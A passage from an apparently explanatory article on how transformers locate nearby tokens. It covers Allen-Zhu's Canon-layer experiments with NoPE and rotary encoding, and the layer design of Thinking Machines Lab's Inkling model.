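To test whether mixing nearby tokens once, early in the network, is enough, Allen-Zhu put Canon layers only in the first block. This recovered a small fraction of the full benefit, and the fraction was smallest in NoPE networks. Allen-Zhu concludes that Canon layers replace rotary encoding for locating nearby tokens, and that a network has to locate them again at every layer.

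The result does not show that information about the original neighbour disappears after the first block. Even if the neighbour's identity is still available, the network may need repeated mixing to share new information, because a neighbour's hidden state changes with depth. For example, if the second block retrieves a new item at one position, a Canon layer in the first block cannot pass it to the next position, but one in the third block can.

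Allen-Zhu also suggests that Canon layers could help a network learn to build long chains of reasoning from shorter ones, because they give the error signal a short path back to earlier tokens at every depth. In some rotary networks, Canon layers did not change how fast the network learned to find the next item, but greatly helped it learn to find items 2 to 16 steps away. All these networks trained for a fixed number of steps, so the results reflect learning speed and don't show what the networks could eventually learn.

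Canon layers also helped NoPE on ordinary text. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, they raised its performance to the level of rotary encoding.

Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, combines several of these sources of order. According to Raschka, 55 of its 66 layers have a sliding window of 512 tokens and the other 11 are global. All 66 use a learned bias that depends on distance and reaches back 1,024 tokens in the global layers. Each layer also has four short convolutions over the current token and the three before it, similar to Canon layers. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) suggests that the convolutions handle local information and leave attention free for other work. Thinking Machines Lab did not publish an ablation of the convolutions, so their contribution is unknown.
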